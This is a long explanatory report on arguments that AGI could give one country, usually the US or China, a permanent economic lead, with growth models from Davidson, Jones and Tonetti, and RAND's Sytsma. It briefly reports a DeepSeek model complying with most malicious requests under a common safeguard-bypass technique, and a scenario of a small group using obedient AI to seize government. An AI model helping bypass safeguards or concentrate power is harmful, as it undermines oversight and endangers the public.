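# Economic Advantage from AGI and the Risk of Misuse by Authoritarian States

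## What the argument claims and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically valuable work that people can do. Some governments, AI companies and researchers argue that a country that controls AGI could gain an economic lead that its rivals never close, and that an authoritarian government with such a lead would probably misuse it. They conclude that democracies should build AGI first and keep their rivals from getting its main ingredients. In practice, the argument is nearly always about the United States and China.

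Written out, it is a chain of four claims:

1. AGI would greatly raise the output of an economy that uses it.
2. Whoever holds AGI could keep the lead, or at least collect most of the gains.
3. An authoritarian holder would have both the means and the motive for misuse.
4. Outside policy can change who holds it.

Each claim can be false even if the others are true. AGI could make every economy grow much faster but spread so quickly that no country stays ahead. Or one country could keep control of AGI, but other governments could have no influence over which country that was. Someone who thinks AI leads fade quickly can still fear AI-driven repression inside China, but has less reason to fear that China will pull far ahead of other countries.

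*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (Mateusz, 2025), written at the research group Convergence Analysis, divides the military version of the argument into separate claims in much the same way. The first is that some possible AI would let a superpower dominate the world, the second is that the US could build it soon enough to justify the cost, and the third is that American dominance would be good. Someone who accepts all three still has to show that a crash programme is the best bet once rivals react to it, because an arms race can leave both sides worse off, including the winner.

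### Terms

In this report, an authoritarian state is one where voters cannot remove the rulers in free elections and neither independent courts nor a free press constrains those rulers. Misuse means a government's use of AI to repress its people or coerce other countries, which excludes use by terrorists. Technological diffusion is the spread of a technology from its developers to others through trade, copying, hiring or theft. Fast diffusion is the most obvious way to lose a lead. A rent is income from controlling a scarce asset, such as an oil field, beyond what it costs to keep the asset in use. If only a few organisations continued to control AGI, much of the income from it would be rent. An export control is a legal requirement to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or services abroad.

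Writers on this subject mean different things by advanced AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI", which he defines in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks at anything a person can do through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. His shorthand is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Others write of superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, while US officials in late 2026 often use "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general. The differences matter because a claim about what superintelligence would do for its owner may not hold for a system that only matches people.

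### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and building one takes compute, talent, data and energy. Compute is the specialised chips, and the processing they supply, that developers use to train and run models. It matters because performance rises fairly predictably with the amount of training, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), illustrates this with invented numbers: if a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million one might solve 40% and a $100 million one 60%. Talented researchers find ways to make training more efficient. An idea that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million, and Amodei guessed that such ideas were cutting the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold a year. Developers have tended to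 spend the savings on smarter models, so cheaper training has not reduced demand for chips. Data is the material a model learns from. Energy runs the chips, both in training and whenever somebody uses the model.

In late 2026, only the US and China have developers at or near the frontier. The strongest public models come from the American firms Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes China as the only other country with well-resourced laboratories chasing them. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have released many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American frontier systems were at least several months ahead of the top Chinese models, but added that such estimates are uncertain. The company says China has the talent, the data and plenty of cheap energy, but that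 these count for little without enough chips, which China lacks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee and, like Anthropic, a leading advocate of an American lead, expected electricity and construction to limit the largest training clusters more than chips would. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that China could outbuild the US and steal its algorithms. If he is right, controls on chips will do much less than Anthropic hopes.

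### From Bostrom to Washington

The idea that one AI developer might get ahead of all the others did not begin as an argument about China. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps even safety from every present and future attack.

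In an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a single project could gain a decisive advantage. If a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would match a budget of ten trillion dollars, which he called a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in ability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but without such a jump he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered two risks that apply to developers in any country: that a small group would monopolise AI's benefits, and that competitors in a race would accept more danger to humanity in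 order to go faster.

The focus on China came later. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy and a critic of the whole approach, argues in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that a general concern about misuse narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022, and that sweeping American export controls followed in October 2022.

Aschenbrenner gave the argument its most sweeping form in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence would give its holder a "decisive economic and military advantage". In his account, billions of automated scientists and engineers would speed up research and solve robotics, and robots would then take over physical labour, including building more robot factories. He thought growth of tens of percent a year plausible, and expected the leader's GDP to far exceed that of other countries within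 a decade at most. The chapter does not model this process, so the case has to rest on economists' growth models.

His military example was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He argued that superintelligence would compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. The war is decent evidence that a gap of decades can settle a conflict, but it is no evidence that AI will compress research this much, which the argument requires.

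Aschenbrenner worried about dictators mainly because a robotic force built to obey one leader would never refuse an order or join a coup, as human soldiers and police can, so the leader could stay in power indefinitely. He also wanted the US to have a lead for safety. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months to make sure its own systems were under control, but it would almost certainly rush if the lead were only two months. He thought an early treaty was fanciful because a country that secretly broke it might gain everything, and he preferred to offer China a deal once the US was clearly going to win.

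Within months, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the theme. Mateusz recounts how it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and how the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that its report cited no evidence that China's government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the US president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, made the economic case in more familiar terms. It compares AGI with mechanisation, electrification and digitisation, and credits the US with leading all three.

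### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy on its own, and if anything feared the reverse, because AI seemed likely to improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, builds quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use military superiority as a threat and offer a share in AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would do better to accept this bargain than to compete.

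Amodei thought even a temporary lead might be enough. His reason, given a few months later in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, was that AI systems can help make smarter AI systems. The essay described two possible worlds for 2026 and 2027. If China obtained millions of advanced chips, both powers would have powerful AI, and China might then pull ahead by directing more talent and capital to military uses. If it did not, the US and its allies would be the only ones with such systems, at least for a time, and might turn that into a lasting advantage. Amodei called this a possibility and said it was unclear whether a world with one leader would last. He also insisted that the aim was to deny China military dominance, and that everyone should enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine. Doing both is hard in practice because hospitals and armies can use the same chips.

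*The Adolescence of Technology* adds most of the reasoning about repression. It argues that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, that there are limits to how cruel those people will be, and that AI could remove the need for them. Amodei accepts that several AI powers might keep one another in check, but argues that each could still crush dissent at home, and its citizens would have no comparable AI with which to resist. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest threat because it combines AI skill, autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state. He ranks democracies with strong AI second, followed by undemocratic countries that host large datacentres, and then AI companies.

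In another 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes even higher stakes. He calls AI the likely "dominant source of military and economic power for any nation" and suggests that a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. He gives no estimate to support the three years in this analogy. His proposed coalition now has firmer rules. Members would share chips freely with each other, work together to deny them to adversaries, and have to renounce AI-powered repression.

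### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership", which sets out company policy and makes much the same case. Both scenarios assume that AI able to transform the economy has arrived by 2028.

In the first scenario, the US has tightened its chip controls, acted against smuggling and overseas workarounds, and curbed distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to gain similar abilities at lower cost. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. The world economy runs largely on American AI, while Chinese firms find few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. The lead attracts allies and talent, which extend it, and gives Washington leverage to seek Beijing's cooperation on AI governance.

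In the second scenario, the loopholes stay open or the US loosens its controls. Anthropic's introduction describes China catching up with and even overtaking America, but in the scenario itself Chinese models remain a few months behind. China still gains on the US because its government pushes AI into the economy and the armed forces faster, and because Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate systems across much of the developing world. Anthropic ranks model intelligence as the most important of four fronts, ahead of domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience, yet its own bad outcome depends on adoption and price. It also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, whereas Aschenbrenner describes a contest that one side wins conclusively.

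Anthropic gives three main reasons for wanting the first scenario: authoritarian governments could automate repression, frontier AI will shape the military balance, and a close contest would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly. To support the third, it reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. These figures are a fair reason to worry about weak safeguards at Chinese companies, but they are little evidence of what China's government would do with AGI.

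Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. Tighter chip controls would hold back its competitors, action against distillation would protect its models from cheap imitation, and official promotion of American AI would bring it customers abroad. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. This interest does not make the argument wrong, and Amodei also wants mandatory outside testing that could block the release of Anthropic's own models. But Anthropic's projection that tighter policy might secure a 12-to-24-month lead needs support from a source with less to gain.

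### Objections

Critics dispute different steps in the argument. One objection is that leads fade. Triolo's Cairo Review essay predicts that the pressure of chip controls will ease as China's own production grows. Mateusz argues that the danger is not confined to authoritarian states, because winning could concentrate power in a small American ruling group and erode the democracy that the effort was meant to protect. He and Triolo both argue that talk of a race may create one. Max Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* calls the coalition strategy contrary to America's own security interests. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the same assumptions that make racing attractive also make it extremely dangerous.

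## How faster growth could let one country outproduce the rest

Aschenbrenner predicted that the leader in AI would soon have a far larger GDP than anyone else, but he didn't model how this would happen. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, offers a simple model. Davidson asks whether a country could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He calls his conclusions tentative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

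### Why the larger economy would pull away

In recent history, output has grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and if both grow by 3% a year, it will still be about eight times as large in a century.

AGI could change this because a country could then buy labour as it now buys machines. If AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, a country can invest its output in more of them, which then produce more output to invest. Davidson and Hadshar, in *The industrial explosion*, describe the physical side of this loop, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Some of the AI systems and robots would do research, so the technology would also improve. Davidson expects superexponential growth,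 in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

According to Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, a feedback loop produces faster-than-exponential growth only if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Compound interest is also a feedback loop, but its doublings all take the same time, so it produces steady exponential growth.

Davidson's illustration uses an equation that meets this condition:

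Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is the number of years since the start, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.02 and two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1. They do not trade, and neither copies the other.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
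| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0 | 4% | 1.00 | 2.0% | 2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 7% | 1.25 | 2.5% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 20% | 1.67 | 3.3% | 6 |
| 24 | 50 | 100% | 1.92 | 3.8% | 26 |

The smaller economy keeps growing faster, but it is 25 years behind the larger economy on the same path. It doesn't reach an output of 2, where the larger economy began, until year 25. As growth accelerates, this 25-year lag means an ever larger gap in output.

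In year 25 the larger economy's output becomes infinite, because the denominator of the fraction reaches zero. A real economy would run out of energy and materials first, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. For centuries, world population followed a similar curve, which would have reached infinity in 2026, but population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year in 1962 and has fallen since. If economic growth hit its limits in year 20 of the example, the leader would be six times as large as its rival, and the rival might later catch up.

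How much a lead matters therefore depends on how fast growth becomes. Davidson considers a leader whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's. At 3% growth, the leader is 14 years ahead. If it keeps that 14-year lead and both economies later double every two years, the lead amounts to seven doublings, making the leader's economy 128 times as large. With growth of 10% a year, the same lead would make it less than four times as large, and with growth of 3.5% the ratio would barely change.

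Davidson thinks doubling times could eventually fall to weeks. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that physical output in a fully automated economy would double roughly every year, which is slower but still fast enough for his argument. The estimate comes from using US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how quickly such an economy could reproduce itself.

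### Would growth speed up at all?

Most economists doubt it, as Davidson acknowledges. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. Their typical forecast was US growth of 2.5% a year, slightly above most official forecasts. They gave a 14% chance to a world in which, by 2030, AI outperforms every software engineer, runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, and controls robots that can do nearly all industrial work. Even in that world, they expected growth of only 3.5% in 2050, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. At 7%, output takes about ten years to double.

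Skeptics of much faster growth argued that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that human labour would still hold back some sectors. Some also pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. This last reason is weak because no economy has been able to manufacture its own workers.

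The historical record can be read as evidence for or against a future acceleration in growth. Roodman (2020) found in *Modeling the human trajectory* that world output over the very long run fits a superexponential path, in which the growth rate itself rises. But the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, a period that includes electrification and the computer. Jones still thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up growth, but expects bottlenecks to slow the process.

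Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put those bottlenecks into a growth model. They treat production as a set of tasks and assume that doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing less of another. A restaurant with ovens that cook instantly can still serve only as many meals as its waiters can carry. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

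(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive tasks are a third of GDP and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3. AI that was infinitely good at all of those tasks would then raise GDP by less than a fifth. If σ were 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

In the full model, automation spreads over time in both research and production. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have in American private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth nears 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite by about 2060. Income never becomes infinite if some essential tasks always need people. Growth then eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti guess is 0.5% a year. Their examples of work likely to stay human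 for decades include caring for a dementia patient through a confused night and running a kindergarten class.

These numbers rest on shaky data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation happened at half the rate ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

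Jones and Tonetti agree with Davidson that growth would explode once machines can do every task. In a review of the literature, Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did the research. The dispute is therefore mostly about how long some tasks will still need people and how much those tasks will slow growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that the final bottleneck will be checking the AI's work. If AI does 99% of a job and people must still do the checking that makes up the other 1%, the job can go no faster than they can check.

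Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about how quickly growth could accelerate. In their model, progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other sectors causes growth to go to infinity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The two models differ partly because this one draws on recent AI progress, while the other uses decades of data from the whole economy.

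Jones and Tonetti's model is mainly a reason to expect delay, because AGI with capable robots would be close to their case of full automation. A country whose AI could do everything on a computer but little in a factory might not pull away from other countries for decades.

### Trade, and the need for half of world output

Unlike the two economies in the table, real economies trade with each other, and if larger economies grow faster, so do larger trading blocs. The US produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading, the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. With that much, it could refuse all trade and still outgrow the rest, so it could also insist on trade terms that preserved its lead.

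He thinks AGI could let a single country outproduce the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%, which he attributes to the industrial revolution. American output is now a third of the rest of the world's. If it grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the US would produce a little over 70% of the total. The same rise would give China two-thirds.

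The historical record supports a much smaller increase. According to Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), Britain had 1.1% of world output in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 9.0% in 1870 and 8.2% in 1913. Much of the eightfold rise came before industrialisation, and Britain's share only tripled from 1700 to 1870. If American output tripled relative to everyone else's, the US would produce half of the world total. If China's did instead, China would produce about 43%. No country produced more than a third of world output in any of the years Maddison covers, from AD 1 to 2001.

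America's share of world GDP rose more steeply, from 1.8% in 1820 to 18.9% in 1913. But the US was catching up with Britain at the time, and its population grew almost tenfold.

Britain's economy also grew too slowly to show what happens when an economy doubles every year or two. Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* puts growth per person at 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870. Britain eventually lost its lead, and by the early twentieth century Americans had higher incomes. Other countries had copied the industrial revolution by then, although Broadberry attributes America's and Germany's overtaking of Britain more to workers leaving agriculture.

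### No country makes everything

Even a country with half of world output would depend on others for essential goods. For instance, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and an isolated US would have to work out for itself how to build them.

Davidson accepts that a sudden break would be expensive. But if it cut every country's output by two thirds, the US would still produce more than half of the total, and it would soon recover if output was doubling every year or faster. This argument works only if the damage is about equal on both sides. A country that lost its supply of new chips could not make more of the AI workers its growth would depend on. Davidson thinks it more likely that the US would decouple gradually, or use the threat of a break to win better terms.

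### Copying

Davidson is least sure about technological diffusion. The leader has to discover new technologies, while other countries can copy them. Copying helped countries such as Japan and China grow much faster than the US during the twentieth century. AI techniques have also spread between countries. DeepSeek built its R1 model on training techniques from American companies. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time per question, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Anyone who buys a robot or a chip can also take it apart to learn how it works.

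The leader would also have strong reasons to share its technology. AI labour is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human workers, and most of these are outside the US. For example, Davidson expects American AI to teach workers in German factories to build better robots, which would then build the next generation there. If only one American company had AGI, it could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains. If several competed, German firms might keep most of the gains instead. In both cases, the German government could tax the factories because they would be in Germany.

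One commenter on the essay objected that copying happens at human speed. If AI made research in the leading country 100 times faster, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also be harder, because few if any people would know the secrets. Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too, and that starting from a finished product is easier than starting from nothing. The commenter answered that at 100 times normal speed, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress, so the copiers' AI would be hopelessly behind. Davidson agreed that this could stop Germany from catching up for a while. But he expected progress in AI software to stall eventually, after which other countries would get equally good AI. If the build-up of robots and factories still had years to go, they could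 catch up then.

A lead of a few months is decisive only if the leader can use it to build factories very quickly. Davidson considers an extreme case in which a single company tries to outgrow the world. It starts with $1 trillion of machinery, buildings and other physical capital, against about $400 trillion elsewhere, and has nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, it would have to double its capital every month. Davidson originally thought this unlikely because he expected a doubling to take about a year just after AGI, but he later found it more plausible because AI would have improved a great deal by the end of the nine months. A country would start much closer to the goal. If the US had a quarter of the world's capital and the rest of the world's stock did not grow, the US would have to triple its own stock to draw level, which would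 take about 19 months if it doubled every year.

### The fear of being next

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might then split in the same way. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

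He replies that members might take the risk anyway, as people who stage coups do, or that AI might help them make promises they could not break. He finds two other replies more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The last reply does not apply to an alliance, because no government has authority over its members.

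### Unclaimed resources

Davidson's second argument, which does not depend on accelerating growth, is that a country could use a temporary lead to seize unowned resources, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have an economy far larger than any possible on one planet.

It is unclear whether new resources would make a leading country dominant or only keep it dominant. A country with 60% of world output might get just 60% of the new resources, especially if others saw the danger and claimed their share. It would get more if the first country to arrive could take nearly everything, but Davidson leaves open whether it could.

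Even if countries divided space resources in proportion to their output, a lead could become permanent. Suppose the US reaches 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Ordinarily, its share would fall once it ran out of things to discover and the others caught up. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system's resources by then, the others would still produce less with the same technology. The argument depends on a country exploiting space on a huge scale before its rivals can, which is much more speculative than a lead in AI or robots.

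### What the leader would have to do

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The government would have to forbid its companies from making profitable sales abroad, which would leave the country poorer in the short run, and foreign customers might turn to Chinese suppliers. Davidson also doubts that Americans would want to shut out other democracies to dominate them.

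Britain tried something similar during its industrial revolution, when it banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) used Board of Trade records to show that the policy grew more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite officials' ingenuity. Parliament repealed many of the bans in 1824 and 1825 and the last controls on machinery in 1843.

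Davidson sees two ways a modern government might try harder to keep its technology from rivals. A small group could seize power in the US and use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, which would let it block any sale it disliked. He thinks it is more likely that the US and its allies would extend their existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead a bloc of its own if it got ahead in AI. An American-led alliance would avoid part of the copying problem because it would include Germany's factories. But by Davidson's figures, the US has about 25% of world output, the EU 15%, Japan 4%, the UK 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. Together that is 50.5%, so if Japan or Britain stayed out, the alliance would start with less than half.

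## When a temporary lead becomes permanent: the RAND model

Davidson's growth argument works only if the leader can keep its technology from spreading, but he doesn't calculate how much copying would close the gap. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), an economist at the American policy research organisation RAND, models both copying, which narrows a lead, and the forces that widen it. His model follows two blocs, a leader and a follower, for 20 years.

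Sytsma uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean a lead that economic feedback keeps widening, so that the follower cannot restore the balance in time to matter. This depends more on whether the lead is growing than on its size. A leader with twice the follower's income has no decisive advantage if the gap is shrinking, while a leader only 10% ahead may have one if the gap is growing. Sytsma adds that such an advantage would not in itself allow the leader to coerce anyone.

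### The equations

Sytsma measures income per person, so the size of each bloc's population plays no part. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means that the two are equal, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. The income gap is

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Here Δy is the gap in income and Δκ is the gap in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. Δx is the gap in technology, meaning how much each unit of human or AI labour produces. Δz is the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI labour each bloc has put to work. α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If the leader's technology is twice as productive as the follower's and nothing else differs, the leader's income is 62% higher. Higher productivity also makes investment more profitable, and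 once capital has fully adjusted, the leader's income is twice the follower's.

Three more equations give the yearly change in each gap:

Change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

Change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

Δh is the gap in hardware, which covers chips, data centres and the energy to run them. The other symbols are constants:

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
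| --- | --- | --- |
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λx | How the technology gap affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How the deployment gap affects its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How the hardware gap affects its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
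| μ | How much higher income expands hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The head start lasts between three months and two years and then fades. After that, the λ terms and the links between the gaps determine how the gaps change. A negative λ means that a gap tends to close, for example because the follower copies the leader's methods. If λx is −0.14 and nothing else affects the technology gap, it halves every five years. If λx is positive, an existing technology gap tends to widen further.

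The "min" and "max" terms account for shortages. A bloc can learn only from AI that it has the hardware to run, so β multiplies the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap. If the leader's deployment lead outgrows its hardware lead, τ pulls deployment back.

Some of the ranges are grounded in data. Sytsma based λz on the spread of smartphones, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% of users, and λh on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The upper limit for μ corresponds to spending 10% of GDP on AI hardware, which he compares to wartime mobilisation. He had no data for β or ρ and let both range from no effect to a very strong one.

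### Three ways for a lead to grow

The fastest way for this to happen is through self-improving AI. If the leader's better systems speed up its AI research by more than copying helps the follower, λx is positive. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) likewise expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

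Learning from deployment can widen a lead even if the follower copies the technology. Companies that use AI generate data and experience that make it better (β), and companies find more uses for better AI (ρ). Sytsma calls this loop the "development flywheel".

The remaining route is reinvestment in hardware. The leader earns more from AI, spends some of the extra income on chips and data centres, runs more AI on them, and learns from running it. A hardware shortage slows the leader too, but it protects the lead if the leader can afford to expand faster than its rivals. In a newsletter summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma applies this to DeepSeek's R1 model, which in January 2025 seemed to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. He argues that such efficiency gains can close a gap in model quality but do not give a country data centres or widespread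 use of AI.

### When a lead fades

If hardware is plentiful and capital adjusts quickly, the lead fades when λx and λz are both negative and

λx × λz > β × ρ

The left side is the combined strength of the forces that close the gaps, and the right side is the strength of the flywheel. When hardware is scarce, the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap, and the condition becomes

λx × (λh + μ) > β × μ

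Sytsma illustrates the model with several imaginary cases. In the "scaling wall", AI progress stalls and rivals copy quickly. In the "development flywheel", copying is nearly as fast but the links between use and improvement are very strong. The "stable gap" lies in between. Putting his values into the two conditions gives:

| Case | λx × λz | β × ρ | With plentiful hardware | λx × (λh + μ) | β × μ | With scarce hardware |
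| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling wall | 0.0625 | 0.005 | Fades | 0.06 | 0.0005 | Fades |
| Development flywheel | 0.04 | 0.81 | Grows | 0.02 | 0.09 | Grows |
| Stable gap | 0.0225 | 0.08 | Grows | 0.015 | 0.01 | Fades |

For the scaling wall, λx and λz are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, so the closing forces are more than ten times as strong as the flywheel. For the development flywheel, λx and λz are both −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.9, so the flywheel is about 20 times as strong as the closing forces.

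With plentiful hardware, the gaps in the flywheel case double about once a year. The gaps are logarithms, so each doubling squares the ratio between the two blocs. A leader with 1.5 times the follower's income would have 2.3 times as much after one year, 5 times after two and 26 times after three. Scarce hardware slows the doubling to once every four and a half years.

Like Davidson's growth equation, Sytsma's equations must stop being accurate at some point. Ord expects AI progress to stop accelerating when developers can no longer shorten the time one generation of AI takes to produce the next. We can therefore use the model to determine whether a lead starts to run away, but not how large it finally gets.

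The stable gap shows that a hardware shortage can also restrain the leader, whose lead would keep growing if hardware were plentiful. When hardware is scarce, the lead shrinks, but so slowly that it takes about 32 years to halve. For a government planning a decade or two ahead, that is hardly different from a permanent lead.

Because the leader's extra capital builds up over years, slow investment delays the effect on income, but it doesn't change the direction of the lead.

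### What the simulations found

Since nobody knows the true constants, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn uniformly at random from a range for each constant. He did 500 runs for each combination of four head-start lengths and fast or slow investment. For each run, he checked whether the lead was fading or growing, and whether the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

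Two blocs that begin with equal income per person end up a hundredfold apart after 20 years if one grows about 26 percentage points a year faster. At that point, if the leader spends 10% of its income on hardware, its annual hardware spending per person is ten times the follower's entire income per person.

| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but less than hundredfold | Hundredfold or more |
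| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The lead faded in about a fifth of runs, regardless of the length of the head start. A longer head start mainly made large gaps more common, partly because some of the head starts are very large. With average values and a two-year head start, the leader gets about 2.7 times ahead in both technology and deployment before copying or feedback has any effect. If investment is fast, those two advantages alone give it seven times the follower's income.

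In the middle group, which made up 28% of all runs, the lead was growing but did not reach a hundredfold. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. These runs count as decisive advantages under Sytsma's definition, although a 30% income gap between countries is not unusual.

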